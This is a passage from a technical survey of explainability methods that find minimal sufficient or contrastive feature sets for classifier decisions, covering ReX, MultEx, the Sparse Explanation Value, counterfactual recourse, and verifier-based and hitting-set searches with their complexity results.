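6. Do all this again from other random splits and average the scores.
7. Starting with a fully masked image, reveal pixels from the highest score to the lowest until the original class returns.

If two rectangles are needed together, each gets a score of 1/2. While ReX splits one of them, it keeps the other visible, because otherwise the model would no longer predict the class. Chockler and colleagues call the score a "sufficient responsibility" because it depends on the size of a sufficient set, whereas the degree of responsibility described earlier depends on the size of a contrastive set.

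The number of queries grows at most in proportion to the number of pixels times the number of random starting splits, but it can be much lower. If one rectangle is sufficient at every level and each split produces equal quarters, seven splits reduce 50,176 pixels to pieces of about three pixels. Testing 14 combinations at each split takes 98 queries, or 1,960 for twenty starting splits. Revealing the pixels one at a time adds a query for each pixel in the final set.

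The savings depend on the assumption that the most important pixels lie in the most important rectangles. Chockler and colleagues accept that this can fail, especially for images altered to fool the model, but say they haven't seen it fail in practice.

The last step essentially calculates effective complexity, with one fixed baseline and the top class as the test, so a poor ranking makes the set too large. If ReX ranks the pixels a, b, c, and b and c alone are sufficient, it still reveals all three and keeps a. The resulting set is sufficient, but it may not even be 1-minimal. Repeatedly trying to remove each pixel until no pixel can be removed would fix this, but it would take more queries.

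The table compares the four methods for an input with n features.

| Method | Queries | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Backward selection | n(n + 1)/2 | Sufficient under the baseline, and 1-minimal |
| Anchors | No fixed number | With 95% confidence, holds for at least 95% of draws |
| ddmin | From about 2 log₂ n to n² + 3n | Sufficient under the baseline, and 1-minimal |
| ReX | At most in proportion to n for each starting split | Sufficient under the baseline |

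None of these methods guarantees a smallest set. Guaranteeing one requires either an exhaustive search or a solver that can use the model's structure. The size found by any of these methods is an upper bound on the smallest size. For an anchor, the bound applies only to its own probabilistic test and holds only with the stated confidence.

### Finding several sets for one prediction

More than one set of features may be sufficient for a model's output, but a search that returns one set doesn't reveal the others. Printing an 896-line web page crashed the Mozilla browser, and Zeller used ddmin to reduce the page to a single line containing a menu. The page had several menus, but ddmin returned only one. He suggests rerunning the search on the rest of the input to look for independent causes.

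After SIS finds a set, it permanently masks that set and searches the remaining features, stopping when they no longer reach the threshold. The sets it finds never overlap, which keeps their number manageable, but the search can miss most of the subset-minimal sets. For the earlier unanimous vote of three, it would return only one of the three subset-minimal sets, because masking one pair leaves a single vote. For a unanimous vote of 21, it would return one of 352,716.

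Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, use a theorem by Sperner to show that n features can have at most as many subset-minimal sets as there are ways to choose half of the features, rounding down. The maximum is 352,716 for 21 features, and a grid of 49 patches could have about 63 trillion sets. Nobody could read a list that long, so a search for several sets has to limit how many it returns or how much they overlap.

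The structured attention graph (SAG) method, from *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020), searches for combinations of image patches on a coarse grid, usually 7 by 7 patches. It guides the search with an attention map (an attribution for images) averaged over each patch. One version tries combinations of only the patches with the highest values. Another uses beam search, which builds several different combinations in parallel and uses the map to decide how to extend them. A combination is sufficient if the model's confidence in the original class stays above a threshold, and minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient.

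MultEx, a tool by Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, instead extends ReX. It scores pixels as ReX does, then places a circular "searchlight" at a random position and masks everything outside it. If the model doesn't output the original class, the circle grows a few times. If that fails, the circle shrinks back and moves towards an area with higher scores. Once the model outputs the original class, MultEx reveals the pixels inside the circle in order of their scores and keeps only as many as are needed to get that class. It runs ten searches by default, then discards sets until the rest overlap by no more than the user allows.

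In a test on 3,923 photographs with the image network ResNet50, the tool found at least two non-overlapping sets for 92% of the images, and three was the most common number. These counts are lower bounds because ten searches may miss some sets and the ban on overlap excludes others.

Looking at several sets can also reveal a mistake that would be missed by looking at only one. In a photograph of a tennis player, two of the sets included part of the racket. A third showed only part of the player's shorts, yet the network classified it as "racket" with a confidence of 0.25, slightly higher than for the other two.

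### Should a set have to restore the class?

MultEx accepts a set only if it restores the original class as the model's top class. The earlier objection to SAG is that its confidence threshold can admit sets that don't do this, and Chockler and colleagues measured how often that happens.

SAG's default threshold is 90% of the model's confidence on the full image. At that threshold, the original class was the model's top prediction for 94% of the sets from the same 3,923 photographs, and for 84% and 86% of the sets from two other collections. At a threshold of 1%, the figure was 2% or less. One set was given as an explanation for a class that the model ranked 831st out of a thousand.

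Few people would choose the 1% setting, which tests what happens when the threshold imposes almost no constraint. At the default, the objection applies to 6% to 16% of sets, which is still too many to ignore. Anyone who wants to count the patches that preserve a classification should check the class itself, which takes no extra queries.

There is also a case for requiring a minimum confidence. Kelly and Chockler give the example of a photograph that a network classifies as "wash basin" with a confidence of 0.6. A tiny set of its pixels restores the class, but with a confidence of 0.04, so those pixels hardly seem to account for the original output. Kelly and Chockler therefore define a stricter kind of explanation with a confidence threshold, and MultEx has an optional threshold too.

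The share of images for which MultEx found at least two separate sets fell from 92% to 48% under the stricter requirement that each set restore both the class and 90% of the confidence. SAG found two or more sets for 30% of images, using its default threshold and no check of the class.

Zeller found a similar effect with crashes. For one random input to the typesetting program troff, three characters were enough to cause a crash. When he required the crash to happen at the same place in the program, reached through the same sequence of function calls, the minimized input grew to 393 characters. The three characters had probably triggered a different bug. If we required every detail of the program's behaviour to stay the same, we would need almost the whole input. The best test therefore depends on the question, and for most classifications it probably requires the same top class and a reasonable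 share of the confidence.

### Recovering a whole family of sets

In *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning*, Tsui, Ye and colleagues (2026) try to find all the subset-minimal sets, including those that overlap. They train a program to propose sets, and a yes-or-no test checks whether each set is sufficient. Deciding what to reward is difficult. If every sufficient set earns the same reward, the program proposes large sets with many unnecessary members. If smaller sets earn more, it keeps proposing the smallest set and neglects the other minimal ones.

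Their example is a server that goes down if its power supply fails, if both of its disks fail, or if one disk and the processor fail. The smallest sufficient set is the power supply alone. The other three have two members each, either both disks or one of the disks and the processor. A search that rewards small size would find the power supply and leave the maintainer unaware of the other three sets.

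Tsui and colleagues instead reward each proposal for what it adds to a group of proposals. They assume that a sufficient set stays sufficient when members are added, so one successful test shows that every larger set containing the tested one is also sufficient. A proposal's reward is the share of sets that it alone in the group shows to be sufficient.

Suppose the program proposes the power supply, the power supply with a disk, and the two disks. The four components have 16 possible subsets, and these proposals together show that ten are sufficient. Without the power supply alone, the other two proposals would settle only six, so it earns a reward for four. The two disks earn a reward for two. The power supply with a disk earns nothing, because the power supply alone already covers every set that contains both. The reward therefore favours removing unnecessary members, but it doesn't punish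 a set for being larger than an unrelated one. (The published version gives larger sets more weight than this equal count does.)

Across eight logical formulas with 14 variables each, the method found an average of 12.1 of the 18.1 subset-minimal sets per formula. A standard method with a penalty for size found 1.3, and two methods that encourage variety found 4.3 each. Those two used 57,600 tests per formula in training, although 14 variables have only 16,384 subsets. Testing every subset would take fewer tests and find all the minimal sets, so the results show that the reward works but don't justify using it on problems this small.

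A harder test used 476 internal components of a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, instead of input features. A set of components counted as sufficient if the model's predictions stayed close to the original when the other components took their values from a different prompt. As with the ladybug, adding components to a sufficient set sometimes made it insufficient, so Tsui and colleagues counted 1-minimal sets and didn't claim that they were subset-minimal.

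For one school subject, the search found 14 sets with a median size of 55. Together the sets used 189 components, but only seven appeared in all 14. Reporting only the median of 55 out of 476 components would hide how little the sets overlap.

Under worst-case sufficiency, a complete family of subset-minimal sets would give three causal counts: the number of influential features, which appear in every set; the number of relevant features, which appear in at least one set; and the size of the smallest set. An incomplete family gives only an upper bound on the first and third counts and a lower bound on the second, because further sets may omit shared features, include new ones, or be smaller.

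## Finding the fewest changes that alter a decision

The searches described so far look for features that keep an output the same, but a rejected loan applicant needs the smallest contrastive set, meaning the fewest features that could be changed to alter the decision. For tabular data, researchers often make this search much easier by allowing each feature only one new value, usually a typical one.

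### The Sparse Explanation Value

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, define such a measure for models with two outcomes. They compare a person with a reference, an imaginary person who has the average or most common value for every feature and whom the model puts in the opposite class. The Sparse Explanation Value (SEV) is the smallest number of features that must switch between the person's values and the reference's to change the prediction.

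The changes can go in either direction. SEV− starts from the person and changes features to the reference's values until the prediction flips. SEV+ starts from the reference and changes features to the person's values until the prediction matches the person's.

The features moved for SEV− form a contrastive set, so if the reference's values are all allowed, SEV− is at least as large as the smallest contrastive set. It may be larger, because values other than the reference's might flip the prediction with fewer changes. The features moved for SEV+ form a sufficient set under masking, with the reference as the baseline. Any worst-case sufficient set is also sufficient under this masking, so SEV+ is never larger than the smallest worst-case sufficient set.

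Sun and colleagues compute both values by trying each feature alone, then every pair, and so on until the prediction changes. Unlike the searches in the previous section, this guarantees a smallest set for that reference, but it is practical only when that set is small. With 23 columns, trying every set of up to six features takes 145,498 runs of the model.

### Two applicants with the same score

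Suppose a lender's model denies a loan to anyone who scores above zero. An applicant's score is the reference's score, −1.0, plus a contribution from each feature. Each contribution is the change in the score when that feature moves from the reference's value to the applicant's.

| Applicant | Contributions | Score | Nonzero count | SEV− | SEV+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5, 0.6, 0.4, −0.3 | 1.2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
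| B | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 1.2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Moving A's first feature to the reference's value lowers the score to −0.3, so one change is enough for approval. B needs two changes, because moving the feature with the largest contribution, 0.7, leaves a score of 0.5. Moving the second feature as well brings it to −0.1. Entropy differs little between the two applicants, corresponding to about 3.3 equally contributing features for A and 3.9 for B.

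When the score is a sum of feature contributions, we don't need to search, because moving the largest contributions first always gives the smallest count. The two directions can still give different counts. Suppose the reference scores −1 and four features each add 1.1, so the applicant scores 3.4. Adding any one of them lifts the reference above zero, so SEV+ is 1. Moving three back still leaves the applicant at 0.1, so SEV− is 4.

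### Important features that don't change the decision

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, look for sets of features that change a decision when replaced by chosen values, and that contain no smaller set that does so. SEV− is the size of the smallest such set when the chosen values are the reference's. One of their examples has a feature that matters to the score but not to the decision, like the nine small columns in the earlier loan model. The decision is "yes" if this score is at least 1:

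A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃

All three features are 1, which gives a score of 22. Removing a feature means setting it to 0. The Shapley values of the score are 6, 6 and 10. A₃ has the highest value but can't affect the decision, because it adds to the score only when A₁ or A₂ is 1, and either of those is already enough for a "yes". The decision changes to "no" only when both A₁ and A₂ are removed.

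One could compute Shapley values for the decision instead, which gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0. But a system that requires both A₁ and A₂ has the same values. Removing either feature flips that system's decision, while the first system needs at least two changes. Fernández-Loría and colleagues also construct a system with the same values in which removing A₃ alone flips the decision.

They found a similar case in simulated credit decisions on loans from Lending Club, an online lending platform. For one rejected applicant, moving either the loan amount or the income to the average was enough for approval. When they made the lender stricter by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant needed both changes. With only those two features free to change, each had a Shapley value of 0.5 under both the original and the stricter policy.

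Sun and colleagues tested how well attributions guide a search for changes, using boosted decision trees that predict reoffending from seven features. They moved features to the reference in the order given by two attribution methods, SHAP and LIME. On average, they had to move about half of the features to flip the prediction, whereas the mean SEV− for such trees was 1.13. As with effective complexity, following a ranking gives only an upper bound on the smallest number of changes needed.

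### What the experiments found

Sun and colleagues computed SEV on six datasets for two kinds of logistic regression, boosted trees and a small neural network. The table gives their averages for one of the logistic regressions over ten splits of the data. The last two columns compare that model with a version they trained to have a low SEV−.

| Dataset and prediction | Features | SEV+ | SEV− | SEV− after training for it | Accuracy before and after |
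|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (high income) | 14 | 2.27 | 1.18 | 1.03 | 85%, 84% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 7 | 1.04 | 1.25 | 1.05 | 68%, 65% |
| MIMIC-III (death in hospital) | 14 | 4.27 | 1.16 | 1.06 | 89%, 89% |
| German Credit (default) | 20 | 1.00 | 1.75 | 1.04 | 73%, 75% |
| FICO (late payment) | 23 | 1.28 | 2.76 | 1.14 | 71%, 68% |
| Diabetes (return to hospital) | 33 | 1.00 | 1.53 | 1.00 | 62%, 56% |

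The ordinary models already have low values, although most use many features. The highest SEV− in the study was 3.58, for boosted trees on the FICO data.

In the MIMIC-III data, more than four features must change before the model predicts that a typical patient will die, but changing only about one reverses a prediction of death. A likely reason is that the typical intensive-care patient lies far from the decision boundary, while the patients the model predicts will die lie only just past it. The FICO data show the opposite pattern.

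Sun and colleagues add a penalty during training to lower SEV−. For each person with the prediction of interest, they replace one feature at a time with the reference's value and penalise the model if none of these changes flips the prediction. They describe the loss of accuracy as negligible, which is fair for Adult, MIMIC-III and German Credit. But on Diabetes the model lost half of its advantage over random guessing, and on FICO the neural network's accuracy fell from 72% to 67%. The paper's Diabetes results for the neural network and boosted trees are identical to its FICO results, probably because of a copying error, so they can't be used to judge how much accuracy those models lost on Diabetes.

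*Improving Decision Sparsity* (Sun, Wang and Rudin, 2024), a follow-up, adds a seventh dataset, about which news headlines people would share, and gets better results. Its logistic regression on Diabetes kept an accuracy of 62% with a mean SEV− of 1.07. Accuracy still fell in some cases, such as from 81% to 76% for boosted trees on the headline data.

For single decision trees, the researchers searched through a large collection of almost equally accurate trees. On all seven datasets, they found a tree with a mean explanation size of exactly 1 that was at most two percentage points less accurate than the best standard tree. But the structure of trees partly accounts for these low values. If a person ends up at a leaf whose neighbour on the same split is also a leaf, changing only the feature at that split flips the prediction.

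A lower SEV− isn't obviously better. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) measures a decision's robustness by the fewest feature changes that flip it, without using a fixed reference. A model with an SEV− of 1 for everyone gives short explanations, but a single wrong entry in anyone's data could reverse their result.

### The reference drives the count

The most serious objection to SEV is that its value depends partly on the choice of reference. *Improving Decision Sparsity* reports that moving the reference closer to the decision boundary raised the mean SEV− on FICO from 2.76 to 4.95 for the same model.

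To see why, suppose we move the reference 40% of the way towards each of the two loan applicants. Every contribution shrinks by 40%, and the reference scores −0.12. A now needs two changes and B needs all four, because each change moves the score less. But SEV+ falls from 2 to 1 for B, because the reference is now so close to a denial that changing one feature is enough.

Sun and colleagues reply that choosing the reference lets an analyst fit the measure to the problem, and that a typical person is a more sensible comparison than an arbitrary point across the decision boundary. They contrast SEV with DiCE, which may use any such point. For one person, DiCE's explanation was that raising the number of juvenile crimes from 1 to 5 would change the prediction to "won't reoffend". This is useless as advice, but it correctly describes the model's behaviour, and an auditor would want to know about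 it. Searching only towards a typical person could miss this kind of fault.

The follow-up paper offers more choices of reference. One version groups similar people from the opposite class and compares each person with the centre of the nearest group. This lowered the mean SEV− from 2.76 to 2.21 for logistic regression on FICO, but raised it from 1.27 to 1.62 for the neural network on Adult.

Another version uses a flexible reference, in which each value may shift by up to 5, 10 or 20 percentile points to wherever the model's score is lowest. Allowing shifts of up to 20 points in the grouped references lowered the mean count for boosted trees on the headline data from 1.76 to 1.53, but left it unchanged for logistic regression on FICO. Flexibility makes the count harder to interpret, since the procedure picks the reference partly to make the count small.

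This problem does not arise for a single decision tree. The researchers treat every leaf with the opposite prediction as a possible reference, and prove that this finds the smallest number of features that must change to flip the tree's prediction.

The choice of reference values can also change which feature explains a decision without changing the count. When Fernández-Loría and colleagues replaced features with their averages, the loan amount alone explained one applicant's rejection. When they instead used the values expected for similar approved applicants, the count was still one, but the explanation was the applicant's income, which was $32,568 lower than expected.

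### Few changes can be large or impossible ones

The number of features changed does not show how much each one changed. The DFKI catalogue therefore separates the sparsity of a counterfactual explanation (how many features change) from its proximity (how far it is from the original input).

Changing few features often conflicts with keeping each change small. In *Improving Decision Sparsity*, an older method that minimises distance changed all 23 features of the FICO data, the largest by about 0.01 standard deviations on average. SEV− changed 2.76 features on average, with a largest change of about 1.8 standard deviations. As an example of an absurd result, the paper describes a 21-year-old who could get a loan by having 15 years of credit history instead of three. Comparing people with a nearby group makes the changes smaller. For logistic regression on the Adult data, it cut the typical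 largest change from 22.6 to 2.9 standard deviations, while the mean number of changed features rose only from 1.18 to 1.34.

The number of changed features depends on how tiny changes are counted. *FCx* (2026) counts every feature whose value differs at all, so a method that changes every feature slightly gets the worst possible result. *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change* (2025) counts a feature only if it moves by at least a set amount. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026), which explains predictions from flight data, reports the number of changed features separately from the size of the changes. The median number of changed features was 3 in one set-up and 5 in the other three, and departure delay changed by the largest amount in all four.

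A short explanation can depend on a change that is impossible to make. Fernández-Loría and colleagues give the example of a system that warns a man about his risk of a heart attack. "You would not have been warned if you were female" is short and true, but it doesn't help him. Their method lets the user assign a penalty to changing each feature, so that the search prefers several changes with low penalties to one impossible change.

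Sun and colleagues instead define a restricted SEV, which keeps chosen features fixed. With age and sex fixed in the COMPAS data, 34% of predictions didn't flip even when every other feature was set to its reference value. The reported mean of 3.20 counts each of these failures as the number of features in the model. If that number was seven, the other predictions needed about 1.2 changes on average. It would be clearer to report the share of failures separately from the mean for the other predictions. Sun and colleagues also warn that fixing features can hide a model's bias, because a fixed feature like sex can never appear in an explanation.

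Insisting on few changes can also leave people without workable advice. *Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning* (2026) recommends changes to whole groups of people. Two changes weren't enough for the harder groups, so lowering the limit from three changed features to two raised the loss, which is higher when the advice works less well, from 0.17 to 0.44 on the Adult dataset and from 0.07 to 0.17 on staff attrition data.

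Studies of users suggest that people care about the number of changes, but care more about whether they could make them. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people to choose between pairs of ways to get a rejected loan approved. Participants chose the option with fewer changes about 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

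In a second study with 41 people, Choudhury and colleagues learned how hard each participant found it to change each feature. Participants then chose between an option that was easier for them and one closer to the original application, and they picked the easier one 80% of the time. Many had firm limits. One would not consider any plan that needed a credit score above 780, because getting there would take years of on-time payments. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) likewise found, with about 200 respondents, that feasibility and trust were the best predictors of satisfaction.

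### Columns that move together

SEV treats each column as independent, even when a real person could not change one without changing another. In an example from Sun and colleagues, changing a man's marital status from "married" to "never married" flips the prediction of a high income, while another column still lists him as a husband.

The Lending Club study has two clear cases. All its loans have the same interest rate and length, so the loan amount fixes the monthly instalment. But in one explanation, the loan falls from $28,000 to about $11,900 while the instalment stays the same. The data also have separate columns for the lower and upper ends of each applicant's credit score band, so an explanation that raises the credit score can count as two changes.

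When two columns record the same fact, the simplest remedy is to merge them into one feature before counting. Features that are more loosely related, such as income and savings, are harder to handle. Sun and colleagues suggest changing such features together, but acknowledge that this requires knowing how the features affect one another.

*Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers* (2026) builds the links between features into the search. On seven datasets, this produced fewer and more coherent changes than an ordinary penalty on the number of changes. Adding a restriction cannot lower the true minimum number of changes, so the ordinary penalty was probably missing smaller sets or accepting more changes to keep each change small.

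## Proving that a sufficient set is as small as possible

A single altered input can prove that a set of features is contrastive, but proving that a set is sufficient in the worst case means showing that no altered input changes the output. This usually requires a verifier, a program that proves statements about a model's output for all inputs in a region.

### How a verifier checks a set

To check a set, we hold its features fixed and let the others vary over their full range or within a small radius. The verifier then looks for an input in this region that the model puts in a different class. It either finds one, proves there is none, or runs out of time.

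The simplest kind of proof carries ranges through the network instead of single values. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) works through a toy network with three features between 0 and 1, three hidden neurons and two classes. For the input 0, 1, 1, the class scores are 15 and 46, so the network predicts the second class. To check whether the second and third features are sufficient, we keep them at 1 and let the first range from 0 to 1. One hidden neuron adds twice the first feature, twice the second and once the third, so its value lies between 3 and 5. Doing the same for the other neurons gives a score of 15 to 22 for the first class and 46 to 55 for the second. The second class always scores higher, so the two features are sufficient.

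Ranges calculated this way can be too wide. If two neurons always have the same value, which can be anything from 0 to 1, their difference is always 0, but subtracting one range from the other gives −1 to 1. When the ranges are too wide to give an answer, a verifier can split the problem into cases. Many networks use neurons that output 0 for a negative input and pass on a positive input unchanged, so the verifier can treat negative and positive inputs separately and get tighter ranges for each. Every split can double the number of cases, and verifiers are still too slow for the largest networks.

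### Freeing one feature at a time

The usual way to find a small sufficient set is remove-and-verify. It starts with every feature held, frees one at a time, and leaves a feature free only if the verifier proves that the held ones are still sufficient. For n features, this takes n checks. Because the checks cover the worst case, one pass produces a subset-minimal set. If the verifier times out on a check, that feature stays held, so the final set is still sufficient but may include unnecessary features.

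The size of the set can depend on the order in which the search frees features. Suppose a model approves a loan when a score reaches a threshold, and one applicant's score exceeds it by a margin of 5.5 points. Freeing each of the model's five features can lower the score by at most 1, 1, 2, 3 and 6 points respectively, whatever the other features do. If the search first frees the 3-point and 2-point features, the score can fall by 5 points. Freeing any other feature could then take it below the threshold, so the search keeps three features. If the search instead frees the two 1-point features and the 2-point feature, the score can fall by 4 points, and the search keeps only two features. Both sets are subset-minimal, but only the set of two is a smallest set.

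Sets found without a verifier are rarely sufficient in the worst case. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* checked sets from two of the query-based methods on 100 images each of handwritten digits, small photographs and traffic signs. The sets from Anchors were sufficient for 25% of the digits, 3% of the photographs and 17% of the traffic signs. For Sufficient Input Subsets, the figures were 22%, 0% and 6%. Neither method promises worst-case sufficiency, so these figures show how much weaker the methods' own goals are rather than a failure to meet them.

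### Why the smallest set is harder to find

Even checking whether one set is sufficient is hard in general. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, describe this problem as co-NP-complete. Roughly, this means that one altered input can show that a set isn't sufficient, but no known type of short proof works for every sufficient set.

To find the smallest set, we need to know whether there is a set of at most k features that preserves the output for every value of the others. Questions of this form, with an "every" nested inside a "there is", make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which ranks problems by difficulty. For general neural networks, finding the smallest sufficient set is at least as hard as any problem on that level. Even with a verifier that could check each set instantly, the search would be impractical in the worst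 case because, under standard assumptions, the number of checks would grow faster than any fixed power of the number of features.

The smallest contrastive set is easier to find, because we only need to know whether some small set of features has new values that change the output, and don't have to check that something holds for every combination of values. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) compares these problems for single models and for ensembles, which combine the votes of many models. In the table, "easy" means that the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

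| Problem | One linear model | One decision tree | Ensemble of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether a set is sufficient | Easy | Easy | co-NP-complete |
| Find the smallest contrastive set | Easy | Easy | NP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient set | Easy | NP-complete | Complete for the second level |

Finding the smallest sufficient set for a single decision tree is computationally hard, even though a person can follow the tree from top to bottom. For linear models, all three problems become hard with an ensemble of just two. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, likewise find that some explanations of plain if-then rules are prohibitively hard to compute.

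These results all concern the worst case. In *Logic-Based Explainability*, Marques-Silva (2024) objects that people too often take them to show what happens in practice. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, can take exponential time but hardly ever does. Solvers for logical problems have also improved enormously over the past two decades.

### Searching with hitting sets

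Every sufficient set must share a feature with every contrastive set, and this allows a search for the smallest set that doesn't test every subset:

1. Keep a list of contrastive sets, which is empty at first.
2. Find a smallest set of features that includes at least one feature from each set on the list.
3. Have the verifier check whether this candidate is sufficient. If it is, stop.
4. Otherwise, the verifier has found an altered input with a different output. Add the features that it changed to the list, after dropping any that weren't needed to change the output, and go back to step 2.

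When the search stops, no smaller set can be sufficient, because a smaller set would miss one of the contrastive sets on the list.

For the applicant with a margin of 5.5, the first candidate is the empty set. The verifier might change the feature that can lower the margin by 6, which reverses the decision on its own, so the next candidate contains only that feature. The other four features can lower the margin by a total of 7, so this candidate isn't sufficient, and the verifier might return the three that can lower it by 3, 2 and 1. The next candidate could contain the features that can lower the margin by 6 and 3. The remaining features can lower it by a total of only 4, so this set is sufficient, and after three checks the search has proved that the minimum size is two.

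However, the list may become enormous before the search stops. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) ran this hitting-set method and a brute-force search, which tries sets in order of size, on small networks for tabular data. With 20 columns, the hitting-set method finished for 23 of 200 loan applicants and brute force for none. With 13 columns, the hitting-set method finished for 8 of 61 heart patients and brute force for 14.

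Both methods finished for all 4,128 cases in a housing dataset with eight columns, but the sets they found had mean sizes of 1.17 and 1.26. Two exact searches for the same minimum should agree. The verifier may have left some checks undecided, in which case the sets were sufficient but not always the smallest.

### Additive models

The search is much easier for a neural additive model, which has a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs. Freeing a feature then uses up the same amount of the margin regardless of which other features are free. For any number of free features, the total is smallest if we free the ones that use up the least. In the loan example, the three features that use up the least total 4 and the four that use up the least total 7, so freeing any four would exceed the margin of 5.5. The smallest sufficient set therefore has two features.

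The effect of freeing each feature isn't known in advance, because it depends on how far a small network's output can move within the allowed range. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) use two stages. First, a verifier sets lower and upper bounds on each small network's worst output and repeatedly halves the gap until the bounds are close enough to rank the features by effect. This can run for all features in parallel. A binary search then finds how many of the features with the smallest effects can be free at once. With 20 features, this search needs only about five checks of the full model.

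The table compares the average number of features in the resulting sets and the time per input with those from remove-and-verify, run in two orders.

| Dataset | Cheapest first | Remove-and-verify, fixed order | Remove-and-verify, least sensitive first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 (36 s) | 16.6 (635 s) | 16.3 (637 s) |
| Credit | 3.8 (133 s) | 12.4 (474 s) | 3.8 (408 s) |
| FICO HELOC | 5.6 (318 s) | 15.6 (146 s) | 9.5 (250 s) |

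On the Credit dataset, freeing the least sensitive features first almost always reached the minimum, so a subset-minimal set can also be the smallest possible. Confirming this required computing the minimum. On FICO HELOC, a home loan dataset, ranking the features made the exact method slower than the others.

Skipping the verifier saves a lot of time but loses the guarantee. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* also tried replacing each proof with a check of 1,000 evenly spaced values of a feature. This took five to seven seconds and gave even smaller sets, averaging 2.7 features on Credit and 3.0 on FICO HELOC. However, a verifier could confirm only 31% of the Credit sets and 25% of the FICO HELOC sets as sufficient. A narrow dip in a small network's output can fall between two sampled values, so sampling can underestimate how much freeing a feature could lower the output.

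### When features interact

Additive models can't represent interactions, such as a debt that matters only when income is low. Refaeli and colleagues allow interactions by letting each small network read several features instead of one. The effect of freeing a feature then depends on which other features are free, so freeing the features with the smallest effects first no longer guarantees the smallest sufficient set.

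Suppose the margin is 4. One small network reads income and debt. Freeing either reduces the margin by 1, but freeing both reduces it by 4. Another network reads age and years in a job, and freeing either or both reduces the margin by 2. Income and debt each reduce the margin least when freed alone, but freeing both uses up the whole margin and leaves two features to keep, age and years in a job. Freeing income, age and years in a job reduces the margin by only 3, so keeping debt alone is sufficient.

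Refaeli and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set is again hard for the second level, even when each small network reads at most a fixed number of features. In the proof, each small network checks one short condition, such as "the first feature is 1 and the fourth is 0", and outputs 1 if it holds. The sum of these outputs minus a half is positive exactly when at least one condition holds. Such sums can express logical formulas for which finding a shortest guarantee is already known to be hard. The theorem doesn't specify how many features a network has to read for the problem to be this hard, so it leaves open whether two are enough.

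One way to make the problem manageable again is to keep the interactions sparse. For example, if income interacts with debt and debt with savings, but none of the three interacts with any other feature, they form a group. When every group is small, a verifier can bound how much freeing each combination of features within a group reduces the margin. An optimisation program then picks one combination per group to free as many features as possible while keeping the total reduction within the margin. The features that remain fixed are a smallest sufficient set for the model.

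Refaeli and colleagues tested this on nine datasets, using models with pairwise interactions and a radius of 0.1, which is a tenth of a standard deviation for numerical columns. For four of the datasets, the table shows the average set size as a share of all features and the average time per input.

| Dataset (features) | Sparse method | Remove-and-verify, fixed order | Remove-and-verify, least sensitive first |
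|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit (20) | 31.3% (216 s) | 66.3% (3,064 s) | 54.8% (1,620 s) |
| HELOC (22) | 21.1% (710 s) | 55.2% (2,991 s) | 62.3% (3,216 s) |
| COMPAS (13) | 19.7% (40 s) | 31.5% (1,334 s) | 23.7% (168 s) |
| California Housing (8) | 15.7% (50 s) | 16.9% (10 s) | 15.8% (10 s) |

On HELOC, the sparse method keeps an average of four to five features, compared with 12 to 14 for the other searches. But these figures probably exaggerate the difference between a smallest set and a subset-minimal one. The slower searches averaged 50 minutes or more, close to an apparent one-hour limit, so they must often have stopped before testing every feature. On California Housing, where remove-and-verify finished in ten seconds, its sets were at most about one percentage point larger.

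Restricting the interactions lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point compared with models that include every pair. On the Bike Sharing data, allowing interactions among up to four features instead of two raised accuracy from 91.6% to 93.0%, but the method then found a usable set within an hour for only 32% of inputs.

### A stricter kind of sufficiency

The other restriction is on the definition of sufficiency. When two small networks share a free feature, Refaeli and colleagues let it take a different value in each. Allowing these impossible combinations makes the networks independent, so their worst-case effects add up.

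A set that passes this stricter test is always sufficient in the ordinary sense, but the test can reject sets that are sufficient. Suppose two networks share one free yes-or-no feature. At "no" they output −2 and 3, and at "yes" they output 3 and −2. The total is 1 either way, so the decision stays positive. But the stricter test lets the feature take a different value in each network, so both could output −2, for a total of −4. The test then requires us to hold the shared feature fixed too.

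When every pair of features was allowed to interact, the stricter method gave the smallest average sets on four of the nine datasets. On HELOC, it kept 38.4% of features, while versions of remove-and-verify kept 72.0% and 77.5%. On the other five datasets, at least one version of remove-and-verify gave smaller sets. On COMPAS, the stricter method kept 50.6% of features and the best alternative kept 39.9%. The stricter method was the fastest on eight of the nine datasets, often by a wide margin. On HELOC, it took about 15 minutes per input, compared with an hour for remove-and-verify.

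The smallest set that passes the stricter test may not be the smallest set that is sufficient in the ordinary sense. For one heart patient, the method returned five features, including the type of chest pain and the resting ECG, while remove-and-verify returned eight. The paper takes the five-feature result as proof that no sufficient set of four or fewer features exists, but by its own definitions, the proof covers only sets that pass the stricter test. On the Diabetes data, where brute force could find the true minimum, that minimum averaged 0.62 features, compared with 0.82 under the stricter test.

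### General networks

Most networks aren't additive, and the practical aim for them is a subset-minimal set. Much recent work tries to reduce the computation each check needs.

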